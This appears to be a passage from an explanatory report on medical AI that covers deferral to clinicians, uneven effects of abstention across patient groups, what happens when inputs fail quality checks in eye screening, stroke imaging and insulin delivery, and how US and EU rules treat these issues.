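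If a system defers the right cases, its accuracy on the rest should rise as it defers more. Accuracy rose at first for both learned programs, but began to fall once one had deferred about 15% of images and the other about 40%. One had learned a shortcut of deferring mostly photographs that showed glaucoma, including those it would have classified correctly. Small changes to the penalty for deferring also caused large jumps in how often the programs deferred, which would make them hard to adjust in a clinic.

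Three of the uncertainty methods improved steadily as they deferred more. SWAG, which creates several slightly different versions of a network and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty, performed best overall. Monte Carlo dropout, another popular method, became less accurate the more it deferred. When the researchers added visual noise to the photographs, only SWAG and one other method still behaved as intended.

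None of the programs classified glaucoma acceptably on photographs from a camera absent from the training data, so the researchers did not test deferral on those photographs. Even for familiar images, the comparison is limited because Wundram and Baumgartner tested only two learned methods on one dataset. Those methods used a fixed penalty for deferral instead of records of clinicians' decisions, so the study did not test the main promise of learning to defer, which is to use knowledge of where clinicians do better.

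Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, did use clinicians' readings. Their system can answer by itself, defer to a radiologist, or defer and show the radiologist the AI's suggestions. The third option is useful because AI suggestions improve people's readings in some cases and worsen them in others. The main dataset contains 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read with and without AI assistance. The researchers looked at 14 possible findings on each film:

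| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists with AI suggestions | 92.3% |
| Deferral without suggestions | 92.0% |
| Deferral with optional suggestions | 97.5% |

The best system deferred 38.2% of cases. Ordinary two-option deferral was no better than using the AI for every case, and Sun and colleagues suspect that the dataset was too small for it to learn a useful rule.

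The gain from optional suggestions is large, but it may have little to do with recognising difficult patients. A routing program given only the name of the finding, such as fracture or enlarged heart, also reached 97.5%, and adding the image did not help. Most of the improvement may therefore come from sending each type of finding to whichever reader usually handles it best, which a hospital could do with a simple table.

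The test was also less realistic than the paper's title suggests. Different radiologists had read different films, so the researchers pooled their readings into one artificial expert. A real hospital would send the case to whoever was on duty. The researchers found the same pattern on two larger datasets, with accuracies of 98.8% and 96.9%, but they had to simulate both the AI's answers and the readings of radiologists who saw its suggestions. Accuracy counts missed findings and false alarms equally, so these figures do not show whether deferral prevented the mistakes that matter most.

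### Unequal effects on groups of patients

Abstention can raise a system's average accuracy while widening the accuracy gap between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied this with five datasets, including 156,848 chest X-rays on which programs looked for pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat an effusion with a chest tube, so a program can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It may then confidently miss patients who have fluid but no tube. These patients most need the diagnosis because they may not have been treated yet.

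An invented example with 1,000 patients who all have an effusion shows what abstention does:

| | Patients with a tube | Patients without a tube | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence answers | 784 of 800 right | 30 of 60 right | 814 of 860 right |
| Low-confidence answers | 60 of 100 right | 24 of 40 right | 84 of 140 right |
| Accuracy if the system answers every case | 94% | 54% | 90% |
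| Accuracy if it defers the low-confidence cases | 98% | 50% | 95% |

Overall accuracy rises by five percentage points, but it falls for patients without a tube. Most of the system's errors on these patients have high confidence scores, so a confidence threshold removes a larger share of its correct answers than of its wrong ones.

The effect of abstaining varied by dataset. In photographs labelled by hair colour, the group with the lowest accuracy did worse as the programs abstained more. On the chest X-rays, that group's accuracy sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. In a language task, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group, but from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. Jones and colleagues also compared the programs with a theoretical reference that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them without regard to group. The real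 programs did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group.

A different kind of inequality arises when the system abstains more often on people who were rare in its training data because it is less confident about them. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that this can amplify existing disparities. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) raises the same concern about small subgroups, which researchers may overlook if they check only broad categories such as sex. Deferral may still be safer for these patients if a clinician sees them promptly, but if review requires a second appointment, the least represented patients will wait the longest.

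Jones and colleagues found that abstention improved results for every group when they first trained the programs to be about equally accurate across groups. That training requires each patient's group in the training data, and developers may not have it, or may not realise that they should group patients by whether they have a chest tube. CoDoC's results are somewhat encouraging because it deferred the cases of women over 70 more often, although it did not have their ages. The AI had much lower specificity than the readers for these women, and deferral recovered much of the lost specificity but did not raise it above the readers' own.

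That analysis covered only age and breast density. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that no benchmark for medical images tests fairness, deferral and clinicians' workload together. To know how a deferral system will treat its patients, a hospital would itself have to measure coverage and errors for each patient group, including errors in the cases that clinicians decide.

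## What happens when an input fails a check?

When software rejects a blurred chest film, the patient still has a cough and the doctor still needs an answer. The system and its users can respond in five main ways:

- retake the image or recording
- request a missing item, such as a laboratory result or a blank tag
- give a partial result with a warning
- switch to a fallback, such as the ordinary reading queue or a preset dose
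- refer the case to a clinician

Clinics often try several of these in order. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme that has used Google's retinal software to screen more than 600,000 people. Staff take up to three photographs of each eye. If none is usable, they widen the pupils with drops and try again. If the software still cannot grade one of the eyes, staff refer the patient.

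### Matching the response to the fault

The best response depends on whether anyone can correct the fault and how long the patient can safely wait. Someone who comes for routine eye screening can usually return next week, but a patient with a suspected stroke needs a decision within minutes.

| Fault | If the patient can wait | If delay is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred or badly positioned image | Retake it, then try another method | Retake it only if that is quick; otherwise a clinician reads the best image available |
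| Missing laboratory value or tag | Request it and hold the result | Give a result marked as incomplete, or refer the case |
| Part of the image unusable | Retake it | Report the usable part with a warning; a clinician reads the rest |
| Possible wrong patient | Hold the result until staff confirm the identity | Confirm the identity at the bedside and hold the result until then |
| Untested device | Repeat the test on a compatible device | A clinician interprets the data without the AI |
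| Lost sensor signal | Reconnect or replace the sensor | Switch to a preset treatment |

A photograph is easiest to retake while the patient is still in front of the camera. *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images* tested a small program that could prompt a handheld camera's operator to retake a photograph immediately. The program agreed with ophthalmologists about which photographs were gradable about as well as the ophthalmologists agreed with each other. The study used stored photographs, so it does not show how many patients such prompts would spare a referral.

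Repeating the same attempt soon stops helping. In the IDx-DR trial, eye drops made more failed examinations usable than second and third attempts did. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports on 3,567 people whose first screening photographs were ungradable. At their next screening, 62% had no retinopathy, 10% had some, and 28% had ungradable photographs again, so another photograph was of little use to that last group. When photography fails, the Scottish programme has an examiner look into the eye with a slit lamp, a microscope with a narrow beam of light.

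A partial result is appropriate when a fault affects a known part of the input. If a heart scan shows the left ventricle clearly and the right one poorly, software can report on the left and leave the right to a cardiologist. A partial result is not appropriate when the patient's identity is in doubt, because if the input came from someone else, every finding would be about the wrong person. A warning beside the result would do little good if another doctor later copied the finding into a letter without the warning.

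### Separate checks or one trust score

A system can treat each check as pass or fail, or combine them into a trust score. The simplest combination is an average, which can hide a serious fault. In an invented example, a chest film scores 0.98 for image quality and 0.95 for metadata, but 0 for patient match, because the bones in the film plainly differ from those in the patient's earlier films:

trust score = (0.98 + 0.95 + 0) / 3 = 0.64

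If the threshold is 0.6, the film passes, and the software gives a result for a sharp, well-labelled image of somebody else.

A threshold of 0.7 would stop this film, but a film that fails one check completely could still pass as developers add more checks. With *n* equally weighted checks, one complete failure lowers the average by at most 1/*n*, so a film that completely fails one of ten checks can still score 0.9.

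Multiplying the scores would give 0 for a film from the wrong patient, but it would also fail a film with no serious fault, because ten scores of 0.95 multiply to just under 0.6. Developers could instead use the lowest score, which is equivalent to running separate checks with the same threshold for each.

Separate checks show staff which fault to correct, but adding more of them increases false rejections. If ten independent checks each wrongly reject 2% of good inputs, together they reject about 18% of good inputs (1 − 0.98¹⁰). It therefore makes sense to reserve automatic rejection for faults that nothing else can offset, such as the wrong patient or a missing essential value. Averaging is more defensible for several measures of the same property. For example, a photograph that is slightly dark, blurred and off-centre may be unreadable even if each defect alone is tolerable.

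It is unclear whether any authorised product combines image quality, metadata and identity in one trust score. IDx-DR has separate quality detectors. RetCAD scores each retinal photograph from 0 to 100 for image quality only, and marks those below 25 as not analysable. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) compared this score with an ophthalmologist's ratings of 260 eyes in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*. Photographs that the ophthalmologist called uninterpretable corresponded to a score of about 32, which is above the cut-off. Even a score for image quality alone can therefore pass images that a specialist cannot read.

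### Google's eye screening in Thai clinics

In the best-known account of how rejected images affect a clinic, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used Google's retinal software at 11 clinics in Thailand. The country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses had been sending photographs to specialists elsewhere and waiting up to ten weeks for an answer, which the software could in principle give in under ten minutes.

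The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the developers had set a strict quality threshold to protect accuracy. Slow internet connections caused further delays, because the system had to upload each image before analysing it. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic screened only ten in the first two hours.

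Under the original protocol, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. For some, this meant losing a day's work or finding transport. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing it.

The team changed the protocol during the study. Eye specialists began reviewing ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records, and the automatic referral ended, Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. A patient then had to travel only if a specialist thought it necessary. The software and its threshold stayed the same, but the reviews took up the time of the same scarce specialists whom the software was meant to relieve.

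Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, with regional specialists reading every image as a safeguard. The sites referred 2,412 patients (31.5%). That total combines referrals for disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so it does not show how many referrals came from the quality check. The study also excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, argue that nobody had yet shown that instant results made patients more likely to attend a referral, and that slow connections and camera problems still lacked validated solutions.

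The software in the Indian programme still rejected many images, even with retakes and eye drops. Brant and colleagues took a random sample of 4,537 images from 45 sites, taken between 2019 and 2023. The software classified 947 (20.9%) as ungradable for retinopathy, and panels of three ophthalmologists classified 596 (13.1%) as ungradable. The specialists could therefore grade at least 351 of the images the software rejected, more than a third. The software rejected 32.5% of images from people over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger people, perhaps because older people have more cataracts and their pupils widen less.

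Brant and colleagues say that the developers chose a strict quality threshold so that the diagnostic program would receive better images, and that each institution could in principle adjust it. A clinic with a specialist on site can tolerate more rejections than one whose patients must travel for a day to see a specialist.

### When a stroke scan never gets analysed

In many strokes, a clot blocks an artery in the brain, and removing the clot usually helps less as time passes. Some hospitals use software that examines a CT angiogram (a CT scan with dye in the arteries) and alerts the stroke team if it detects a blockage. Similar products check head scans for bleeding.

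If the software sends an alert only when it finds a blockage, a doctor who gets no alert cannot tell why. The software may have analysed the scan and found no blockage, or the scan may have got stuck on the network, failed a quality check or crashed the program. The doctor may reasonably assume a negative result in every case.

Processing failures are common enough to matter. In *Accuracy of artificial intelligence software for CT angiography in stroke* (2023), Mair, White and colleagues ran a program called e-CTA on 668 angiograms from six earlier stroke studies. It processed 545 (82%), even though the researchers retried every failure at least once. Of the 123 scans it never processed, 107 had failed during upload at the first attempt, 14 had been cancelled and two had failed during analysis. Experts' ratings of image quality had no significant link with failure, so a check for blur would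 have done little to predict which patients went without a result.

The study's counts imply that 60 of the 123 unprocessed scans showed a blocked artery. e-CTA missed another 97 blockages on the scans it did process, so a hospital relying on alerts alone would have received none for 157 patients with a blocked artery. Agreement with the experts on blockages was 69% for the processed scans and 57% when Mair and colleagues counted every scan. The scans dated from 2005 to 2018, and older ones failed more often, so a hospital with new scanners and automatic uploads might see fewer failures.

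The review *How to Improve the Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke by Modern Technologies* describes a test in which a rival product, Viz LVO, did better. Researchers analysed 650 angiograms, and the software failed to process 41 cases because of metal in the body, too little dye, movement or uneven spacing between slices. The failure rate is about 6% whether or not the 650 include those 41.

A hospital may also miss failures if it checks only the AI system's own log, which has no entry for a scan that never arrived. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes software that looked for fatty liver on CT scans taken for other reasons. The team searched a separate reporting database and found 3,178 potentially eligible scans over 60 days, 481 of which had never reached the AI server. The system rejected another 1,706 because of slice thickness or uniformity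 and analysed the remaining 991. Missing an optional liver check probably did these patients little immediate harm, but the same gap in a stroke service could delay treatment.

Every scan should have an explicit status, such as "analysed, no blockage detected" or "not analysed, patient moved". A separate timer can catch scans that never reach the software. In the Viz LVO test, processing took five minutes on average and eight at most. Without the software, clinicians at the test hospital had waited 32 minutes on average for notification, and up to 116. A hospital with similar processing times could set an alarm for ten minutes after each scan and have staff call a radiologist if no status had appeared.

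Some products stop when the input is poor. *Evaluation of Siemens Healthineers' StrokeSegApp for automated diffusion and perfusion lesion segmentation* describes MRI software that rejects a scan if the patient moved too much or the signal from the dye is too weak. But such checks can miss faults. *Robust Quantification of Affected Brain Volume from Computed Tomography Perfusion* cites cases in which software that maps blood flow in the brain failed to detect problems like these and issued wrong reports, which radiologists had to correct.

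### Insulin delivery without a glucose reading

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin all the time, so an automated system that delivers it cannot simply stop when an input fails a check. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness within hours, and too little can lead to a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. A clinician cannot review each dose, so the system needs a fallback that starts automatically.

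These systems have three components: a sensor that measures glucose under the skin, a controller that calculates the dose, and a pump. The FDA regulates each under its own rule so that different companies can supply the parts. The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) covers the sensors, and *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) covers pumps that take commands from other devices. In December 2019, the FDA created the category for the controllers, called "interoperable automated glycemic controllers". All three rules put the devices in class II, the middle of three risk classes, and add requirements called special controls.

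One special control for controllers requires the manufacturer to specify what the connected sensors and pumps have to do, and to have a detailed strategy for ensuring that they meet those specifications, according to the text that Innolitics reproduces. In practice, manufacturers name particular models and can use electronic pairing to exclude others. The Omnipod 5 algorithm, whose latest version the FDA (2025) cleared in December, works only with compatible sensors and pumps, as does a Medtronic program that acts on predicted low glucose (FDA, *510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026).

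Another special control requires manufacturers to show that treatment stays safe when communication between the devices is interrupted, lost or restored. They must also test whether the system correctly handles and records critical events, such as a blocked tube, during the gap (Innolitics reproduces this passage too). When the agency authorised the first stand-alone controller, it warned that lost communication could lead to incorrect insulin delivery (Health Data Management, *FDA clears interoperable automated glycemic controller*).

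Omnipod 5 shows how a fallback can work, in a clearance summary from Innolitics:

1. In full automated mode, the algorithm adjusts insulin according to recent sensor readings.
2. If no reading arrives for 20 minutes, or while a new sensor is warming up, the system switches to a limited mode. The user then receives no more than the preprogrammed basal rate, the steady background dose.
3. When a valid reading arrives, full automation resumes.

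The user can also choose manual mode, which turns the algorithm off. This option depends on the pump. According to Innolitics' *QFG · Alternate Controller Enabled Insulin Infusion Pump*, the FDA's definition requires the pump to be usable both alone and with connected devices.

Limiting the dose makes sense because the controller cannot determine without a reading whether extra insulin would help or harm. The preset rate still carries some risk, since even the usual dose could be too much if the user's glucose was already falling when the signal disappeared. The user therefore needs an alarm and another way to measure glucose, such as a finger-prick test.

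An implausible reading is harder to handle than a missing one because the system still receives a number. Developers can set limits on the value and on how quickly it changes. For example, a glucose sensor might report 6 mmol/L and then 16 mmol/L five minutes later. Glucose rarely rises that fast, so a controller could ignore the second reading and wait for another. A falsely high reading is especially dangerous because it could prompt extra insulin. But a sensor that drifts upwards slowly could stay within both limits, and a finger-prick test might be the only way to find the error.

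### When rejection does more harm than a doubtful answer

A strict check can leave many patients without an answer. Poschkamp and colleagues compared IDx-DR, which gives no diagnosis when images are poor, with RetCAD, which warns about poor images but still gives a score. The study included 1,716 patients at a German diabetes centre, where staff took the photographs without using eye drops. IDx-DR rejected the images of 438 patients (25.5%), and another 133 had no images or an incomplete set. RetCAD flagged the images of 120 patients (7%) as poor.

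The researchers then calculated what would happen if the centre referred everyone with a positive result or no result. For RetCAD, they used the scores even from images it had flagged:

| | Patients referred | Patients with severe retinopathy missed |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 900 | 2 |
| RetCAD, manufacturer's threshold | 369 | 13 |
| RetCAD, lower threshold for disease | 766 | 2 |

With the lower threshold, RetCAD missed as few severe cases as IDx-DR and needed 134 fewer referrals. But the researchers chose that threshold using the same patients, so it may do worse on other patients. IDx-DR would also have rejected fewer people if staff had used eye drops, as they did in its pivotal trial.

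The calculation assumes that everyone attends the referral. Suppose 100 people with retinopathy have poor photographs, and the software would correctly flag 60 of them. If it gives results and 80% of those it flags attend the eye clinic, the clinic sees 48. If it rejects all 100 photographs, the clinic sees more than 48 only if more than 48% of the people attend. People may be less willing to travel because of a bad photograph than because of a positive test. Eyewire News' *Study reports high sensitivity in diabetic retinopathy screening using smartphones* puts attendance after referral from primary care below 10% in many countries, though this trade-press figure may not hold for any particular clinic. A clinic that uses the cost-based threshold for deferral should therefore include the cases that would go undiagnosed because its own patients miss appointments.

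Retakes can also do harm. A repeat eye photograph takes only a few minutes, but a repeat X-ray or CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation, and a repeat angiogram requires more dye. In an emergency, any retake can delay treatment.

Frequent rejections also encourage staff to work around the check. The Thai nurses who edited rejected photographs may have been trying to spare patients a journey, but brightening a dark image can make it pass without restoring detail that the camera never recorded. If software refuses every X-ray with a blank side tag, a hurried radiographer might enter "left" just to get a result. The metadata would look complete but might be wrong. Letting staff override the check openly and record their reason would at least preserve evidence of the original fault. The hospital could use those records to find a threshold that is too strict or a room that needs better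 lighting.

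## What do regulators require?

US and EU rules require manufacturers to describe the inputs their software needs, test it under realistic conditions and warn users about poor images. For the most part, the manufacturer decides how the software checks an input and what it does when the check fails. The regulations do not provide an alternative quality threshold for a clinic that finds the manufacturer's too strict.

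In the US, the FDA puts most diagnostic AI software in class II and sets binding special controls for each type of product, so the maker of a program that reads retinal photographs has different duties from the maker of one that reads chest X-rays. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists these controls.

### Retinal software

The rule for retinal diagnostic software, 21 CFR 886.1100, has especially detailed requirements on inputs. The FDA created this category when it authorised IDx-DR. A manufacturer must:

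- document how the camera's characteristics are likely to affect performance, and set minimum specifications
- document how the system manages component failures that could lead to incorrect patient reports or operator failures
- measure how much the results vary with the user and the camera
- provide a training programme on taking and processing good images, and test its effect on users
- explain in the labelling how to obtain good images, and warn about factors that spoil them
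- write a protocol describing how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness

IDx-DR's four-hour operator course is one way to meet the training requirement, and EyeArt's two-camera study shows one way to measure how much the camera affects results.

However, the rule does not explicitly require the software to detect a poor photograph. Under its wording, a manufacturer might rely instead on camera specifications, training and a printed warning, although FDA reviewers would probably ask what happens to a blurred photograph. The rule also requires manufacturers to report sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, but it does not specify how to count patients whose images cannot be graded. That choice can change the apparent sensitivity, as it did for IDx-DR.

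The labelling must also warn that the software provides only a screening diagnosis and that it is critical to advise the patient to get follow-up care. This warning is the closest the rule comes to regulating the handoff. The rule does not cover what the next clinician should receive, such as the rejected photographs or the reason for rejection.

### Radiology software

The eCFR has separate rules for several kinds of radiology software:

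| Software | Rule | Notable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Marks possible abnormalities | 892.2070 | Show that it improves readers' performance |
| Judges whether a lesion looks cancerous | 892.2060 | Show that it improves readers' performance |
| Finds and characterises disease | 892.2090 | Test the software alone and with its intended users |
| Alerts clinicians to urgent scans | 892.2080 | State the requirements for input images |
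| Measures structures, with planned updates | 892.2055 | Tell users about each update |
| Guides the operator during a scan | 892.2100 | Measure the quality of the resulting images |

The first five rules all require the manufacturer's labelling to describe the compatible imaging hardware and protocols in detail, as well as situations in which the software may fail, such as poor image quality. The manufacturer must also test the software on enough images from each important group, including groups defined by how staff acquired the images. A hospital can therefore expect some evidence about the types of scanner the manufacturer intends to support.

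The rules allow manufacturers to describe compatible hardware with a general specification instead of a list of models, in which case a metadata check that compares model names would have no list to use. The rules also do not require the software to block scans from unlisted machines, so a manufacturer can describe its compatible scanners in the labelling and still sell software that accepts any file of the right format.

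The triage rule deals with failed inputs indirectly. By definition, triage software does not remove cases from the reading queue, and ordinary care remains the default for every case. If the software never analyses a stroke scan, a radiologist should still read it in the usual order. But the rule does not require the software to report that the analysis failed, so a doctor who has come to rely on alerts could mistake the absence of one for a negative result. The manufacturer must show that triage is effective, for example that clinicians review urgent scans sooner, but the rule does not specify how to count scans that the software could not process.

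For software that helps with diagnosis, the main safeguard is the clinician, who makes the final decision. The manufacturer must show that clinicians perform better with the software than without it. This is useful evidence about the usual case, but the rules do not require tests with deliberately faulty inputs. The results are therefore little help in predicting what clinicians do when the software gives a confident answer about the wrong patient's film.

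The FDA published the rule for measurement software in June 2026. It covers products with a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes future modifications and how it will test them, so that it doesn't need a new application for each. A plan that covered new scanners might spare manufacturers a wait like Eyenuk's when it added a camera to EyeArt, but they would still need to test the software on each scanner.

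The last rule in the table covers programs, such as Caption Guidance, that analyse a scanner's output and guide the operator. The FDA therefore treats some input checks as medical devices in their own right. Makers of these checks must test them with representative users and patients, supply training and warn that only qualified medical professionals should interpret the images.

### A test that requires image checks

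21 CFR 892.1001, published in August 2025, contains the clearest requirement to check an image before analysis, although it does not mention AI. The rule covers software that calculates the concentration of iron in the liver from MRI scans. Doctors use the result to decide whether certain patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, need deferasirox, a drug that removes iron, and to monitor the treatment.

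The labelling must include "instructions for acceptance testing of images prior to processing" and quality assurance procedures for the data processing. The manufacturer must also test how far off the measurements are on average and how much they vary when repeated.

The reason is probably that the software turns the brightness of an image into a number that affects treatment. If staff use the wrong scanner settings, the number may be wrong even though the picture looks normal. Many AI measurements have the same weakness, and the FDA could in principle add similar wording to the rules for AI software. That would still leave important choices open, since the liver rule does not set the acceptance criteria or specify whether a person or a program should apply them.

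### Software that escapes device regulation

Some clinical software is exempt from device regulation under US law. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes part of the legal test. Software escapes only if it meets all four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or measuring device.
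2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or makes recommendations to one, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that reads chest X-rays fails the first condition, however well it explains its answers, but one that compares a patient's prescriptions with a published guideline may meet all four.

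In January 2026 the FDA issued new guidance on how it applies this test. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the guidance as final. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. According to KevinMD's opinion article *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026), the agency will not enforce device requirements against such software if the recommendation is clinically appropriate and the clinician can review its logic, data sources and guidelines. The FDA still claims authority over opaque models, tools for time-critical decisions and software that replaces clinical judgement. A program that predicts sepsis would therefore normally remain a device.

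The guidance also recommends telling the clinician about missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. Suppose a program recommends a drug whose dose depends on kidney function, but the patient's latest kidney result is missing. The doctor needs to know this to review the recommendation independently, and can then order the test before prescribing the drug. The guidance does not specify how a program should detect a corrupted value, or how many values can be missing before the program should stop making recommendations.

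This advice on faulty inputs is for developers who want their software to stay outside device regulation. Software that analyses images cannot stay outside it, so the advice does not apply, even though a missed tumour may do more harm than a poor drug suggestion.

KevinMD reports that consumer wearables can now display blood pressure, oxygen saturation and glucose-related signals without being regulated as medical devices, if the seller markets them only for wellness and makes no diagnostic claims. Clinical software that accepts readings from wearables may therefore receive some from products that no regulator has assessed for accuracy. Checking only the wearable's brand and model would not reveal this.

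### The 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

In January 2025, the FDA published broader draft guidance for software that is a medical device. Under the draft, manufacturers would describe each input and its source, including compatible devices that supply images or signals, and tell users how to provide the data correctly. The draft also covers the equipment used to collect training and test data, performance in different groups, and monitoring after release, when a change in the inputs could make the software less accurate.

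The FDA marked the draft "not for implementation" and asked for comments by 7 April 2025. It does not appear to have finalized the draft. The draft creates no legal duty, but manufacturers may still follow it because it shows what reviewers are likely to ask.

RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* reports that two large trade associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, asked for recommendations tailored to different kinds of device. Industry commenters complained that the draft concentrated on complex AI and neglected simpler systems. This complaint is reasonable for input checks, because a program that measures one distance on an X-ray may need only a few fixed rules, while one that combines images, laboratory results and notes can receive bad data in many more ways.

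### The discussion paper on generative AI

Generative AI systems produce new content, such as a draft radiology report or a reply to a patient. Their inputs are harder to specify than a retinal photograph. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that these systems can accept open-ended inputs and produce different outputs from similar inputs, so testing every conceivable input is impractical.

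On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose a change in policy. The agency asks for views on how to assess risk, what evidence to require before sale and how to monitor products afterwards.

The paper ranks risk on two axes. One is the activity that the software performs, which has four levels in the account given by Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026):

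- information that does not direct the user, such as a score for heart disease risk
- information that directs the user towards an action, such as firm advice to seek emergency care
- action under a clinician's supervision
- fully autonomous action

The other axis is how severe the consequences of relying on an incorrect output would be, from limited to severe. Recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high risk, even though the software only provides information. An autonomous system that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks as lower risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Software for patients may also rank as higher risk than software for professionals, because patients are less able to spot a mistake.

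Neither axis measures the quality of the input. A risk score has the same place on the grid whether it comes from a complete record or one missing half the laboratory results. The paper addresses input faults later, in the ten areas in which it suggests testing each product. One area includes recognising implausible values and converting units, which would cover the confusion between milligrams and millimoles described earlier. Another covers whether the output changes when someone rephrases or reorders the input.

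### Escalation to a clinician

*Escalation* means directing a patient to more urgent or more expert care. The paper treats it as a skill that developers should test, and counts both escalating too little and escalating too much as errors. A program that sends every user with chest pain to hospital will not miss a heart attack, but it will also send many healthy people to a crowded emergency department. Innolitics says the paper counts this as harm. Adding "talk to your doctor" to firm advice does not make the advice less directive, so it does not lower the risk.

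The proposed tests would measure how long a program takes to escalate as a patient's condition develops, and whether it gives false reassurance. A separate area covers uncertainty and deferral to clinicians. False confidence about disputed or outdated information would count as a safety failure there. For systems that carry out several steps on their own, the tests would also check whether a person can intervene before an irreversible action.

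These ideas resemble the deferral rule discussed earlier, which penalizes both missed disease and needless review. But the FDA's paper does not specify how much evidence is needed. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, notes that the paper does not specify how much scrutiny applies to each part of the risk grid, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. The paper also leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices.

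The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which could change when manufacturers find input faults. Monitoring could include repeating the original tests, watching for gradual changes in performance and having independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells regulatory services to developers, has argued for this exchange since 2024. It says that a study before sale tests only one version of a product on one population, while monitoring can reveal problems that nobody predicted.

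That argument applies well to inputs, since no developer can foresee every camera or way of recording a laboratory result. Reviewing samples also wouldn't depend on somebody noticing a problem, as adverse-event reports do. But it might miss rare faults. If a fault affects one case in 300, a random sample of 300 cases has a 37% chance of containing no affected cases ((299/300)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Patients would also be exposed to the fault while evidence accumulated.

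### What the comments asked for

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with a wide variety of advice. They came from patients, care providers and technology companies, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports a framework based on independence and consequences but wants the FDA to refine it. The Chamber, whose members include device manufacturers and healthcare systems, argues that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

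Provider groups focused on responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that they want technology companies to be accountable for safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their products. A doctor usually cannot inspect the training data or work out why a model gave a particular answer, so the argument is strong for faults inside the software. It is weaker for some input faults. For example, the manufacturer cannot see that a nurse has selected the wrong patient from a worklist, though it can design the software to ask for confirmation.

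The FDA intends to turn responses to its request for input into formal guidance. In an interview cited in Mondaq's article on the request, Rick Abramson, who directs the agency's digital health centre, said to expect both broad guidance and narrower documents on particular topics. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes a discussion draft that would divide responsibility for health AI between the FDA and the federal office for health information technology, and let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis. The draft is open for comment until 1 December.

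### The EU's device regulation

Two EU laws cover medical AI. The Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, already applies, and its Annex I sets general safety and performance requirements for all devices. Unlike the FDA's special controls, these requirements do not differ by type of AI software.

Several concern inputs from other equipment:

- Section 14.1 requires the whole combination to be safe when a device works with other equipment, and the manufacturer must state any restrictions on the combination.
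- Section 14.5 requires devices that operate together to be compatible in a safe and reliable way.
- Section 17.1 requires software to perform repeatably and reliably, and requires the manufacturer to reduce the risk from a single fault.
- Section 17.4 requires the manufacturer to set minimum requirements for hardware, networks and security.
- Section 23.4 requires instructions that identify the equipment needed for a safe combination, or any known restrictions.

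Under these requirements, the manufacturer of the chest X-ray program has to consider the X-ray machine as well as its own software. If the program works safely only with certain detectors, the manufacturer has to state that in the instructions. A blurred film is less obviously covered. The manufacturer would have to address it through *risk management*, the process of identifying and reducing hazards, but no section sets a standard for image quality.

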